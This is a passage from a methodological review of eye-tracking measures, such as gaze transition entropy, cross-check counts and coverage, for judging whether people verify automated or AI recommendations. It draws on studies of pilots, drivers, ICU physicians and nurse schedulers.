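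| Conditional entropy, three fixations per visit | 1.09 bits |
| Conditional entropy, 150 samples per second | 0.03 bits |

SGE also varies with what the researcher counts. Dourado and colleagues calculate it from each AOI's share of gaze samples, which amounts to its share of time. If V's visits filled the five minutes exactly, lasting one second on the recommendation, four on the data and five on the other task, SGE would be 1.25 bits by time, compared with 1.35 by visits. No AOI can receive much more than half of the merged visits, because another AOI has to come in between, so SGE by visits can hardly fall below 1 bit as long as gaze moves between AOIs. An operator who looks at the other task for 95% of the session and glances up now and then would have a low SGE by time but not by visits.

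GTE values from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers used the same formula, AOIs and rule for repeats. Differences in these make results hard to pool, and they are easy to miss because the measures share a name.

### Short recordings make gaze look too regular

Researchers usually put the observed proportions straight into the formula, which statisticians call the plug-in method. This makes GTE too low in short recordings. If a recording has only one departure from each AOI, each row of the transition matrix has a single count, so the observed transition gets a probability of 1 and GTE is zero, however erratic the person's gaze is. The problem is milder in longer recordings, where some rare transitions still have not occurred and chance unevenness in the counts lowers GTE just as a real pattern would.

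For a recording of n transitions, the expected shortfall is approximately

shortfall in bits ≈ free parameters ÷ (2n ln 2)

The free parameters are the row probabilities that can vary independently. With three AOIs and merged visits, each row has two probabilities that must add up to 1, so only one is free, and the matrix has three free parameters. At V's 110 transitions, the shortfall is 3 ÷ (2 × 110 × 0.693), or about 0.02 bits, which is negligible. At 20 transitions, it is 0.11 bits, a fifth of the true value. With ten AOIs, the matrix has 80 free parameters, and the shortfall is about 0.5 bits even at 110 transitions.

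The estimate also varies by chance. For an operator who behaves like V, its standard error is about 0.1 bits at 110 transitions and a little over 0.2 at 20, so chance affects a single recording more than the bias does. Averaging over many people reduces the chance error but not the bias, so a study with a hundred participants and very short recordings would give a precise but biased estimate.

The bias is most harmful when the conditions being compared yield different numbers of transitions. If people have less time for each recommendation in one condition, their recordings will be shorter and their GTE will come out lower. The researcher may then report that time pressure made their scanning more predictable, when only the amount of data changed.

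A similar bias may affect the multimedia study. Krejtz and colleagues computed entropy for ten AOIs by maximum likelihood, another name for the plug-in method. Mean entropy was 0.38 for students with the interactive simulation and 0.49 for those with the static illustration. The simulation group also made over a third fewer fixations, which lowers the estimate, so the bias is in the same direction as the predicted effect. The bias could explain a good part of the difference, but the published averages don't show how much.

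The Miller–Madow correction, a standard remedy, adds the expected shortfall back to the estimate. For GTE, the researcher counts the destinations that occurred in each row, subtracts one from each count, adds up the results and divides by 2n ln 2. If a recording of 20 transitions gives 0.41 bits and every possible move occurred at least once, the correction adds 0.11 bits and gives 0.52. The correction relies on the same approximation as the formula above, so it works poorly when most cells are empty. A researcher can also cut every recording to the same number of transitions, which makes the bias more nearly equal across conditions but doesn't remove it.

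Entropy estimates from very short windows can't be corrected. Dourado and colleagues calculated entropy in the three seconds before each change of speaker. They note that people often kept looking at the same person for longer than that, which left no transitions. A window with one transition always has a pair entropy of zero, and a window with two can't have a pair entropy above 1 bit. For V, the ten seconds after a recommendation contain about four transitions, and the formula predicts a shortfall of 0.54 bits, more than the 0.52 it is supposed to correct.

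Researchers who study verification therefore have to pool the transitions from many such windows into one matrix and compute gaze transition entropy once, because averaging the values from separate windows would keep the full bias.

### When the last look is not enough

GTE treats gaze as a first-order Markov process, in which the next AOI depends only on the current one. An ordinary checking routine can break this assumption. Suppose an operator reads the recommendation (A), checks the data (D), returns to the recommendation, turns to the other task (T) and then starts again. The next look after A goes to D half the time and to T the other half, so GTE counts each move from A as random and comes to 0.5 bits when averaged over all rows. But every move is predictable from the current AOI and the one before it. A second operator who chooses between D and T at random after each look at A has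 the same GTE and SGE.

Researchers can test the assumption that where people look next depends only on where they are looking now. Krejtz's group used a method by Besag and Mondal to test whether a recording looks unusual among all the sequences with the same starting point and transition counts. It will if the next fixation also depends on earlier ones. According to Wollstadt, Hasenjäger and Wiebel-Herboth (2021), in *Quantifying the Predictability of Visual Scanpaths Using Active Information Storage*, the assumption held for most but not all of the viewers Krejtz's group studied, and such tests have not become standard practice. In their own experiment, in which people searched two pictures for a difference, fixations before the current one carried information about the next in 74% of trials.

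Wollstadt's group proposes a different measure, active information storage (AIS). It is the amount by which knowledge of the past reduces uncertainty about the next fixation:

AIS = entropy of the next fixation − entropy of the next fixation given the relevant past

If the past is just the current AOI, AIS equals SGE minus GTE, or 0.83 bits for V. With a longer past, AIS can be higher. For the operator with the fixed routine, it rises from 1 bit with a past of one look to 1.5 bits with a past of two. For the operator who chooses at random, it is 1 bit in both cases. AIS with a two-look past therefore distinguishes these two operators, even though they have the same GTE.

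Choosing how much of the past to include is difficult because each added fixation multiplies the number of rows in the matrix. With eight AOIs, a past of one fixation gives 8 rows and 56 free parameters, and a past of two gives 64 rows and 448 free parameters. In a recording of about 870 fixations, the estimated conditional entropy would be too low, on average, by 0.05 bits with one past fixation and by nearly 0.4 bits with two, and AIS would be too high by about as much. The algorithm therefore starts with no history and adds an earlier fixation only if it gives significant information beyond what the chosen ones already provide. It stops when no remaining fixation does. It judges significance by comparing the data with shuffled versions.

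Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues compared the two measures in a driving simulator. Eleven drivers had to hold 120 km/h on a two-lane highway. Twelve times, the car in front slowed sharply and the driver had to overtake. The drivers' recordings averaged 866 fixations. The researchers defined eight areas of interest, including the mirrors, the speedometer and the lanes ahead. They split each event into a baseline of five fixations, the period before the lane change, and the period from the lane change until the driver returned to the right-hand lane.

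Five fixations are far too few to estimate entropy, so the researchers estimated the transition probabilities from each driver's whole recording. They gave each move a local value, −log₂ p(j | i), which measures how surprising the move was for that driver, and averaged these values within each period. For V, a move from the recommendation to the data has a local value of 0.15 bits, and a move from the recommendation to the other task has a local value of 3.32 bits. This method makes good use of short periods, but it measures how well the moves fit the driver's habits over the whole drive, which is not quite the same as how regular they were within the period.

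Before any adjustment, gaze transition entropy (GTE) and active information storage (AIS) were both higher during overtaking than at baseline. GTE measures how unpredictable the next fixation is, and AIS measures how predictable it is from earlier ones. Both could rise because they add up to the total entropy of the next fixation, which grew as drivers used more of the areas of interest while overtaking. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each measure by the joint entropy. A rise in raw GTE alone doesn't show whether people's gaze became less orderly or they looked at more places.

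For four of the eleven drivers, fixations before the most recent one helped to predict the next. In this group, the adjusted AIS rose after the lane change (p = 0.018), while the adjusted GTE showed no significant change (p = 0.11). For six drivers, only the most recent fixation helped, and gaze became more predictable by both measures. The remaining driver had no significant AIS and was excluded from the analysis. The time available to start overtaking made no difference to either measure.

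The researchers conclude that AIS detected a change that GTE missed, and the results are consistent with this, but the evidence is thin. In the group of four, the estimated change in GTE was also towards greater predictability, and it was slightly larger in magnitude than the change in AIS (−0.076 compared with +0.062). It was not significant partly because the model had only about 4 degrees of freedom for GTE, compared with 37 for AIS. A significant result for one measure and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the two measures differ significantly. The drivers also had no assistance system during this drive, so the study relates to checking an automated aid only by analogy.

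AIS has the same limitation as GTE. It is also a sum over all AOIs and their histories, so renaming the AOIs doesn't change it. V and N both have an AIS of 0.83 bits. Because AIS takes more of the gaze history into account, it helps a researcher recognise that someone has a routine, but it doesn't show whether the routine includes looking at the evidence.

### What entropy is good for

Entropy can still be a reasonable measure of scanning in general, and it does not require the researcher to decide in advance which transitions matter. Testing all 90 possible transitions between ten AOIs requires correcting for multiple tests, which may hide real effects. With entropy, each person has one score, so the researcher runs one test.

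In the card game, Cao and Sweetser compared winners and losers on the share of gaze and the dwell time in each of the six AOIs, and no significant difference remained after correction for multiple tests. Both entropy measures did differ between the groups (p = 0.044 for transition entropy and p = 0.019 for SGE). The differences are small, and the researchers had no single transition in mind beforehand to test instead. A researcher studying a new display in a cockpit or control room is often in the same position, because operators may well scan differently but nobody knows where the change will appear. A difference in entropy is then a reason to check the transition matrix for where the scanning changed.

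Entropy can also be computed where labelled AOIs are hard to draw. *Real-Time Mobile Transition Matrix Entropy Based on Eye and Head Movements* (Krejtz, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that divides an imaginary sphere around a moving person into plates of equal size and computes entropy from the moves between plates while the person is still working. In a collaborative task about climate change, the measure distinguished phases of interaction from watching a video. The plates don't correspond to particular objects, so the method can show a change in how someone looks around but not whether they have stopped consulting a particular source.

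A change in entropy can also have many causes. Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues list workload, drowsiness, alcohol and anxiety among the conditions that earlier studies have linked to it. An operator whose GTE rises after an aid is introduced may be checking the aid more, checking it less, tired or busier. To find out which, the researcher has to look at where the operator's eyes went after leaving the recommendation. Researchers studying verification know from the start that this is their question, so they have little reason to begin with a measure designed for cases where the question isn't known.

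## How can glances between the recommendation and the data be counted?

The most direct measure of checking is the number of times gaze moves between the recommendation and the raw data. The hypothetical operator V made 90 of these moves in five minutes and N made 10, so their cross-check rates are 18 and 2 per minute. Unlike the entropy measures, a cross-check count requires the researcher to specify which region holds the evidence. Specifying that region is enough to distinguish the two operators.

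Researchers can also report these moves as a share of all transitions (82% for V and 9% for N) or as a number per recommendation. If the aid issued ten recommendations in the five minutes, V averaged nine moves per recommendation and N averaged one.

All these figures include moves in both directions. A researcher who counts only moves from the recommendation to the data gets 9 per minute for V, half the two-way rate from the same recording, so researchers need to state which moves they counted when they publish a rate.

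### What to divide by

A rate per minute suits monitoring tasks, in which the aid's output is always displayed and keeps changing. It works poorly when recommendations come one at a time with quiet periods in between. If V's ten recommendations were spread over an hour and V still made nine moves for each, the rate would fall from 18 per minute to 1.5, although V checked each one just as much. The number of moves per recommendation is a better measure for separate recommendations.

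The share of all transitions corrects for some people moving their eyes more than others, but it also depends on the rest of the work. If the unrelated task gains a second window and V makes 110 extra transitions between its two windows in the same five minutes, V's share drops from 82% to 41%, even though V checks as often as before.

Trial length matters when people choose how long to take. In the multimedia study by Krejtz and colleagues, students who spent longer on the page made more fixations, so the researchers included viewing time in their analysis of fixation counts. Researchers usually correct for trial length by dividing the count by time, but the resulting rate can mislead for a single decision. If two people each look at the data once and return to the recommendation, and one answers after 6 seconds and the other after 12, their rates are 20 and 10 transitions per minute. The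 slower person may just have thought for longer after the same check. It is safer to report the raw count and the decision time separately.

These averages don't show how a person spread the checks across recommendations. V's 90 moves could be nine for each of ten recommendations, or 45 for each of two and none for the other eight, which V would have followed unchecked. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs to know when each recommendation appeared.

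### From the recommendation to the response

Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe "event-triggered fixations", which are looks that a researcher relates to a particular event. Their example is whether a pilot looked at the autothrottle's mode display after it changed to a setting in which the automation no longer controls airspeed. With an automated aid, the period of interest starts when a recommendation appears and ends when the person responds.

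The simplest event-timed measure is whether the person looks at the data at all in that period. Averaged over many recommendations, it gives the share that the person checked. It also counts checks that the cross-check rate misses. N visited the data ten times, five of them from the unrelated task. If N read a recommendation, glanced at the other task and then looked at the data, that visit was a check, even though N's gaze never moved directly from the recommendation to the data.

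An experiment with an imperfect alarm shows why the period matters. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, had students watch four engine gauges while doing two other tasks. A red alert announced most engine failures but missed some. The researchers split the gaze recordings into alarm periods, which ran from the alert to the student's correct response or for 10 seconds at most, and the time in between. Over three ten-minute blocks, students with the least reliable alarm spent a growing share of their viewing time on the monitoring task. This growth came entirely from the periods without an alarm. During alarms, the share fell over time in all the groups that had one. The overall figure therefore hid two opposite trends, one in how people watched for failures that the alarm might miss and the other in how they responded to alerts. (The researchers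 drew one AOI around the whole monitoring task, so these are dwell shares rather than glances between the alert and the gauges.)

Another measure is the delay between the recommendation's appearance and the person's first look at the data. An unchecked recommendation has no such delay, so averaging only the recorded delays can be misleading. Suppose one person checks every recommendation after 3 seconds, and another checks only one in ten, after 1 second. The second person would have the shorter average delay despite rarely checking. Researchers can avoid this problem by treating each unchecked recommendation as a delay that had not ended by the time of the response, as statisticians do with patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. At a minimum, they should report the share of unchecked recommendations alongside the average delay.

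A return loop is a visit to the data that comes directly from the recommendation and is followed by a return to it. It suggests that the person is comparing the two, because they go back to the recommendation after seeing the data. A loop involves three visits in a row, but a transition matrix records only pairs, so it gives only a range for the number of loops. V visited the data 50 times, came from the recommendation on 45 of those visits and went to it after 45, so between 40 and 45 of the visits were loops. For N, the number is between 0 and 5.

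### Coverage

None of these counts shows whether the person looked at the right data. For that, the researcher needs coverage:

coverage = necessary data items visited between the recommendation and the response ÷ necessary data items

This is the click score from the AutoCAMS experiments with looks in place of clicks.

Suppose an aid recommends paying an invoice. The screen shows four items to check it against: the order, the agreed price, the delivery note and the supplier's bank details. All four need checking, because a mismatch in any of them would make the payment wrong. The recommendation appears at 0 seconds, and three people each approve the payment at 12 seconds.

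P reads the recommendation for 1.5 seconds, looks at the order and returns to the recommendation, then does the same with the price, the delivery note and the bank details. Q's eyes move at the same times as P's, but Q looks at the order, the price, the order again and the price again. R reads the recommendation, looks at all four items in a row and returns to the recommendation once.

| | P | Q | R |
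|---|---|---|---|
| Moves between recommendation and data | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Cross-check rate per minute | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Delay to first data visit | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Return loops | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% | 100% |

P and Q score the same on every measure except coverage. If a fraudster had changed the bank details, only P would have had a chance to notice. R has a quarter of Q's cross-check rate but twice the coverage.

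P and R differ only in reading order. Krejtz's group describe three ways to study a page with text and a picture: text first, picture first, or switching between them. A person who finishes one part before starting the other can take in everything while shifting their gaze between the parts only once. The group's students were learning to solve a puzzle without an automated aid, but anyone with a recommendation and its evidence on one screen can use the same orders. A low cross-check rate can therefore mean that a person ignored the evidence or that they read it all in one go.

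R also made three moves from one data item to another, which the cross-check rate leaves out. In some tasks, these moves may be the most important part of the check. Reichenbach and colleagues point out that the relation between readings distinguishes similar faults in AutoCAMS. A student therefore has to compare readings, such as the tank level and the flow, and could do so without looking at the aid's message again. Researchers studying such tasks should also report moves among the data items.

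Coverage takes more preparation than the other measures because the researcher has to list the necessary items for each recommendation in advance. This is feasible in AutoCAMS but harder when the evidence is a long document, where the researcher could mark the sentences that support or contradict the aid's claim and treat each one as an item. The researcher also has to decide how long a look must last to count. A single fixation of 80 milliseconds may be enough to see that a warning light is red, but it is too short to read a paragraph. Coverage also misses any step other than looking, such as the interventions that the hardest AutoCAMS faults require.

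### Layout and size

Large regions attract more looks than small ones, even from someone who isn't interested in them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had to account for this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a study set in a simulated intensive care ward. Nineteen physicians wearing eye-tracking glasses assessed patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They could look at a paper chart, a vital signs monitor, a patient mannequin and a screen with an AI recommendation. These regions differed in size, and each filled more or less of the view as the physicians moved around the room.

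The researchers therefore divided each region's share of gaze by its share of the view. The monitor received 12.5 times as much gaze as its size would predict, the AI screen 6.5 times and the chart 1.6 times. The mannequin's ratio was 1.3, which was not significantly different from chance. Without this correction, looks that landed on the mannequin because it filled much of the view could have been mistaken for interest in the patient.

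The same reasoning applies to transitions. If the aid fills a share a of the view, the data fill a share d, and fixations land at random, the probability that two successive fixations fall on the aid and the data, in either order, is

2 × a × d

If each region fills 10% of the view, this comes to 2%. If a designer doubles the size of the data region, it rises to 4%, so the expected number of cross-checks doubles even though the person's intentions haven't changed. The formula only gives a baseline, because nobody's gaze is truly random. Researchers who compare conditions can avoid most of the effect of region size by using the same layout in each.

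The distance between the recommendation and the data probably affects the count too. When they are side by side, looking again takes almost no effort. When the data are on another screen, people have a reason to look once, for longer, and then rely on memory. A difference in cross-check rates between two displays could therefore be due more to the layout than to the people.

### Looking before the recommendation appears

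All the event-timed measures start when the recommendation appears. A person who studied the data beforehand may already have formed a judgement, and can compare the recommendation with that. These early looks can make a later look unnecessary, although they aren't checks of the aid's output.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports more results from the simulated ward. For each of six patients, 38 physicians examined the data and chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI recommendation and chose again. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves and made a third of them unsafe, with doses far too high or too low. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

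The gaze data came from the 19 physicians for whom the eye tracker worked. They made about 960 fixations on the AI screen after an unsafe recommendation, compared with about 700 after a safe one. But they did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after an unsafe recommendation. Festor's group take this to mean that the physicians did not go back to the clinical data to investigate why the advice might be unsafe.

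The physicians had just examined the patient and committed to a dose when the AI made its recommendation. If it suggested an extreme dose, the difference from their own figure may have been enough for them to reject it. The sample was also small enough to miss a modest increase in looks at the data. A researcher who counted only looks after the recommendation would see no sign that dangerous advice prompted extra checking. Because the researchers counted fixations separately before and after the recommendation, readers can at least see that both explanations are possible.

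Researchers can do the same with coverage and report one figure for each period. An early look should count for less if the data may have changed since. Mumaw and Billman use the term "neglect latency" for the time between fixations on an AOI. Measuring it from the last look at a data item until the recommendation appears shows how old the person's information was. For example, a tank level read three seconds earlier is probably still right, but one read ten minutes earlier may not be.

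An early look at the data should count as preparation for judging a recommendation only if the relevant evidence was already visible. Herdt, Lau and colleagues used a similar condition in three methods for inferring from gaze whether a control room operator already expected an alarm. Each method requires a fixation on the relevant reading shortly before the alarm and also considers how the reading was behaving, for example whether it was close to the alarm threshold or fluctuating drastically. A look at a normal reading would give the operator little reason to expect an alarm.

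### Objections to counting glances

One long look may verify a recommendation better than many short ones. R's single pass through the invoice data was as complete as P's four separate visits, and someone who reads a source document carefully for a minute makes only two moves. A higher cross-check rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean better checking. Measuring coverage solves most of this problem, and the researcher can also record the viewing time for each necessary item. However, longer looks are not always better. Mumaw and Billman note that a few studies have linked short fixations to expertise, possibly because skilled pilots take in information more efficiently.

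A person who remembers a value doesn't need to look at it again, as may have happened with the physicians. Researchers can record looks made before the recommendation appears, or they can design the task so that memory doesn't help. They can show the data only after the recommendation appears, or change the values just before it does. In AutoCAMS, for example, a new fault can push readings out of their normal range, so a student who relies on a gauge reading from a few minutes ago may have the wrong value.

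Peripheral vision can also replace a direct look. According to Mumaw and Billman, pilots can notice how fast the airspeed or altitude is changing while looking at another instrument, though they often then look straight at anything meaningful they pick up this way, which the tracker does record. The objection is weaker for text and figures, because someone could see a bar moving or a light turning red out of the corner of their eye but could hardly read a bank account number that way. If a person never fixates on the text or figures, that is strong evidence that they didn't check them.

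Repeated switching might be a sign of confusion rather than care. The best evidence for this comes from *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026). In each of 60 trials, 30 people were shown a text prompt with two AI-generated images. They chose the image they preferred, with no time limit, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The number of switches between the images predicted with 66% accuracy whether confidence was high, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common answer.

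Unsure people might take longer and make more switches for that reason alone, so the researchers also calculated switches per second. People switched 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low, 0.34 times when it was medium and 0.31 times when it was high. The medium and high rates were both significantly below the low-confidence rate. However, the effect is too small for anyone to infer much about a single decision. Over the average response time of 11 seconds, people would switch 4.2 times at low confidence and 3.4 times at high.

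The two regions were competing images rather than a recommendation and its data, so this applies to checking only by analogy. There was no correct answer to verify, and people had to switch between the images to compare them. With an automated aid, low confidence can also be a good reason to look at the data again. Repeatedly returning to the same items without looking at the ones still missing would suggest confusion. Q did this with the order and the price, which shows up in coverage but not in the number of switches.

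In the same experiment, people's gaze shifted towards the image they were about to choose during the final second before they responded, and by the moment of the decision it was on that image about 80% of the time. If something similar happens with recommendations, a last look back at the aid's message may be part of accepting it rather than a further comparison. Researchers could count return loops with and without the one that ends in the response, to see whether their conclusion depends on it.

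The most serious objection to counting glances is that people can look at evidence without taking it in. Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment by Sarter and colleagues, published in 2007, in which 20 pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747-400. The researchers put the autopilot into a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent when it should. Four pilots made sure the right mode was set in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display of the wrong mode and did nothing. Some may not have taken in which mode it showed, and others may not have known what the mode would do. Gaze data can't distinguish between these explanations or show what a pilot was thinking about.

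The objection weakens high scores much more than low ones. A person who never looks at a figure almost certainly hasn't checked it, but looking at it doesn't prove that they have. Full coverage therefore shows that someone could have verified the recommendation, and researchers need other evidence that they did. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the best evidence of awareness. With an automated aid, though, the action is informative only when the advice is wrong.

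Researchers can also ask people what they saw. Reichenbach's group stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings were related. Eleven students had followed the false diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed. Four of those five seemed not to have been fully aware of what was on the screen when they checked. Such questions interrupt the work, so researchers can't ask them after every recommendation. Asking them at the end of a session would show how far to trust the coverage scores from earlier in the session.

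## Do the indices separate people who check AI advice from people who follow it unchecked?

The indices may separate the two groups, but the studies so far do not show it convincingly. One study reports that gaze patterns separate people who rely too much on AI alarms from people who rely on them appropriately. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers decided who was relying too much. Other studies relate gaze to whether people agreed with an AI, but people can agree with or without checking. These studies also do not establish whether transitions separate the groups better than dwell share does.

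### AI alarms in a monitoring task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *RelEYEance*. They recorded people's eye movements during a monitoring task in which an AI suggested alarms. They focus on time-critical work such as drone monitoring, where every second spent checking an alarm delays the response to it, so they define appropriate reliance as a good trade-off between deciding fast and verifying the AI's suggestions. This definition is closer to Moray and Inagaki's standard, which allows for the drawbacks of looking, than to the click score from AutoCAMS, which measures only whether the check was complete.

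The researchers used these recordings to build a model, also called RelEYEance, that estimates from gaze how much a person relies on the AI's alarms. They report that verification-related gaze patterns distinguished appropriate reliance from overreliance and underreliance, and that these patterns influenced how well people did the task. In a second study, the model detected overreliance and underreliance while people were still working. A system could use the model to warn someone who has stopped checking the alarms.

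Fewer indices are useful when detection has to happen during the task. The few seconds after an alarm contain too few transitions to estimate entropy, though it is immediately clear whether the person has looked at the evidence. But the reported finding concerns verification-related gaze patterns in general, so it gives no particular reason to prefer transitions to dwell share.

### What counts as overreliance?

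To test whether gaze separates people who check AI advice from people who follow it unchecked, a researcher first has to sort them into those groups. One way is to judge by outcomes, counting acceptance of a false alarm as overreliance and rejection of a true one as under-reliance. Wu and colleagues object to using outcomes alone because this can overlook whether people verified the AI's messages. Someone who accepts a true alarm without checking it would be counted as relying appropriately.

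Another way to define overreliance is to include gaze, for example by counting every alarm that a person accepts without looking at the scene. This includes unchecked acceptances that can't be identified from outcomes alone. But the predictions of a gaze model will then match the labels because both come from the same eye movements, and they would match just as closely if looking at the scene had nothing to do with checking.

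A gaze model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how overreliance was labelled. Suppose an AI raises 100 alarms, of which 90 are true. An operator looks at the scene for 60 of them and judges all 60 correctly. The operator accepts the other 40 without looking, and 36 of these are true. A gaze model flags all 40 as overreliance. If the labels are based on gaze, the model is right about all 100 alarms. If they are based on outcomes, only the four false alarms that the operator accepted count as overreliance, so the other 36 flags count as errors and the model's accuracy is 64%.

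Wu and colleagues include verification in their definition of appropriate reliance, which creates a real risk of circularity, though their labels may not be circular. They have released their code and data, so other researchers can check whether the labelling rule uses any gaze measure. Testing the model on a second study doesn't remove the risk if the same gaze rule labels the new data. High accuracy would then show that the model works for new people, which matters for a warning system, but not that the gaze patterns reflect checking.

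The reported link with task performance is better evidence, since performance can be measured without an eye tracker. But if the performance score rewards speed, part of the link could arise just because looking at the scene takes time. People who look more would score lower on speed whether or not they take anything in.

The AutoCAMS experiment by Bahner and colleagues avoided the problem because the label, catching the false diagnosis, and the predictor, clicks during earlier faults, came from different trials and different kinds of data. A researcher could do the same with gaze by measuring cross-check rate and dwell share while the AI is right, then testing which better predicts who accepts a later false alarm.

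### Agreeing with an AI on a puzzle

A simpler approach is to compare gaze with how closely people's answers match the AI's. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, showed people a picture of a structure made of 15 coloured cubes and asked what it would look like from above or below. People answered by colouring a four-by-four grid to the right of the picture. An identical grid on the left stayed blank until the person had filled in four squares, then showed the AI's suggestion. There was no time limit. The researchers analysed 347 trials from 35 people, each of whom worked with an AI of high, medium or low accuracy.

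The picture is the raw data here, so the display has the regions needed to study verification. But Cao and Huang measured gaze as the share of viewing time spent on the AI's suggestion. They compared this share with agreement, the proportion of the 16 squares on which the person's final answer matched the suggestion. They also asked people after each trial how much they had relied on the AI.

The correlation between gaze share and agreement was 0.19 for both views from above and views from below, although the paper's abstract calls it strong. Gaze share therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in agreement. The correlations with self-reported reliance were higher, at 0.30 and 0.37. The tests treated all the trials as independent even though each person contributed about five of each kind, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values of about 0.01 suggest.

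Agreement with the AI is a poor sign that someone followed it unchecked. A person who ignored the AI and solved every puzzle correctly would still agree with it whenever it was right, so their agreement rate would equal the AI's accuracy. The table compares this hypothetical person with the real participants.

| AI's accuracy level | Agreement if a perfect solver ignores the AI | Agreement of the participants |
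|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 98% |
| Medium | 97.5% | 90% |
| Low | 49.4% | 55% |

The participants agreed most with the best AI, but so would someone who answered well without looking at it. This is plausible for views from above, where people got 99% of the squares right in a practice trial without the AI. For views from below they got only 49% right, so many of them probably needed help. Even then, high agreement doesn't show whether they copied the suggestion or compared it with the picture first.

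The gaze measure is similarly ambiguous, because a person has to look at the suggestion both to copy it and to check it. Suppose two people each spend 8 seconds on the suggestion, 20 on the picture and 20 on their own grid. One looks back and forth between the suggestion and the picture to see whether the colours fit. The other studies the picture first, gives up, and then looks back and forth between the suggestion and the answer grid, copying one square at a time. Both have a dwell share of 17% on the suggestion.

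Transitions would separate these two people, and because the display has only three regions, so would the number of visits to each. But transitions between the suggestion and the answer grid are also ambiguous. Someone who has worked out the whole answer alone may compare it with the suggestion square by square, to judge the suggestion against evidence already taken in. A researcher could use clicks to distinguish this from copying. A copier looks at a square in the suggestion and then changes the matching square in the answer, while a person who is comparing mostly changes nothing.

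The timing of looks hints that people used the suggestion both to check their own answers and to get help. Cao and Huang split the time after the suggestion appeared into halves. For the harder views from below, people spent 17% of their viewing time on the suggestion in each half. For the easier views from above, they spent 9% in the first half and 17% in the second. People may have solved the easy puzzles themselves and then compared answers, but turned to the AI straight away for help with the hard ones. If so, the 17% in the second half reflects checking on the easy puzzles and getting help on the hard ones.

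Since Cao and Huang's gaze measure was viewing time, their results don't test whether transitions would have predicted agreement any better.

### Which moves predict agreement?

A later analysis of the same 347 trials does include transitions. In *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023) tried to predict each person's final agreement with the AI before the trial ended. They started with viewing times, gaze shifts between the three regions, task behaviour and personal background, then removed the least useful features one by one. They report reliable estimates by halfway through the trial.

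The remaining features were viewing time on the answer grid, shifts from the answer grid to the suggestion, all shifts to the suggestion, trial duration, difficulty, familiarity with AI, and how well the person's answer already matched the AI's. They did not include shifts from the suggestion to the picture, which a person makes to check a suggestion they have just read.

It would be wrong to conclude that moves between the suggestion and the picture carried no information. If gaze reaches the suggestion only from the answer grid or the picture, then all shifts to the suggestion are the sum of these two. Write GS for shifts from the grid to the suggestion and PS for shifts from the picture to the suggestion. A regression with weights a and b on the two features that remained contains

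a × GS + b × (GS + PS) = (a + b) × GS + b × PS

Shifts from the picture to the suggestion therefore enter the prediction with weight b, even though they aren't listed as a separate feature. Shifts in the opposite direction may have dropped out because people who look from one to the other often look back, which makes the second count nearly redundant.

A feature's inclusion in the final model is also weak evidence that it matters, because the procedure removed features only until the rest met a threshold of p < 0.25, far more lenient than the usual 0.05. And a shift that helps predict agreement doesn't necessarily indicate unchecked following, since people can also agree with advice after checking it.

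Cao and colleagues also predicted a second measure of reliance, the share of viewing time on the suggestion. All six possible shifts between the three regions remained in this model. This illustrates the circularity problem, because every shift to the suggestion begins a visit there and every visit adds viewing time. Counts of shifts would therefore help to predict the share of viewing time even if neither was related to reliance.

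The agreement model used viewing times and gaze shifts together. Some shifts added to the prediction beyond the other features, but the model does not show whether shifts alone would predict better than dwell share alone. These data could be used to test the claimed advantage of transitions, but that comparison has not been made.

### Explanations in a nurse-scheduling tool

Changes in dwell share between two versions of a display are even harder to interpret, because the display differs. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a tool that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift. Sixteen participants (12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses) wore eye-tracking glasses while they accepted or declined six suggestions. They did this twice,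 once with the suggestions alone and once with a short explanation under each suggestion, such as that the change would reduce overstaffing.

Rollwagen and colleagues defined three areas of interest (AOIs): the suggestions with any explanations, a list of rule violations, and the shift plan. When they added explanations, the median share of fixation time on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, and the share on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Both changes were significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the need for "manual visual verification" in the plan.

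The shares can't establish this, because they add up to 100%. Suppose a planner spends 120 seconds looking at the shift plan, 32 at the suggestions and 16 at the rule violations. The plan's share is 71.4%. If explanations are then added and the planner spends another 21 seconds reading them, the plan's share falls to 63.5%, even though the planner still looks at the plan for 120 seconds.

Extra reading may be only part of the explanation. Average time on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, while the total for the three regions stayed almost the same, at 163 and 162 seconds. On average, participants therefore seem to have moved some of their time from the plan to the other two regions. But times varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 82 and 67 seconds for the plan, and Rollwagen and colleagues did not find a reliable change in absolute times.

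Even a real drop of 20 seconds in viewing time wouldn't necessarily mean less checking. If an explanation mentions overstaffing, the planner knows to look at the number of staff on that shift, which is in the top row of the plan. Without the explanation, the planner might search through several nurses' rows to work out what the suggestion was for. Viewing time could therefore fall because the planner searches less but still checks the suggestion, or because the explanation leads the planner to skip the check.

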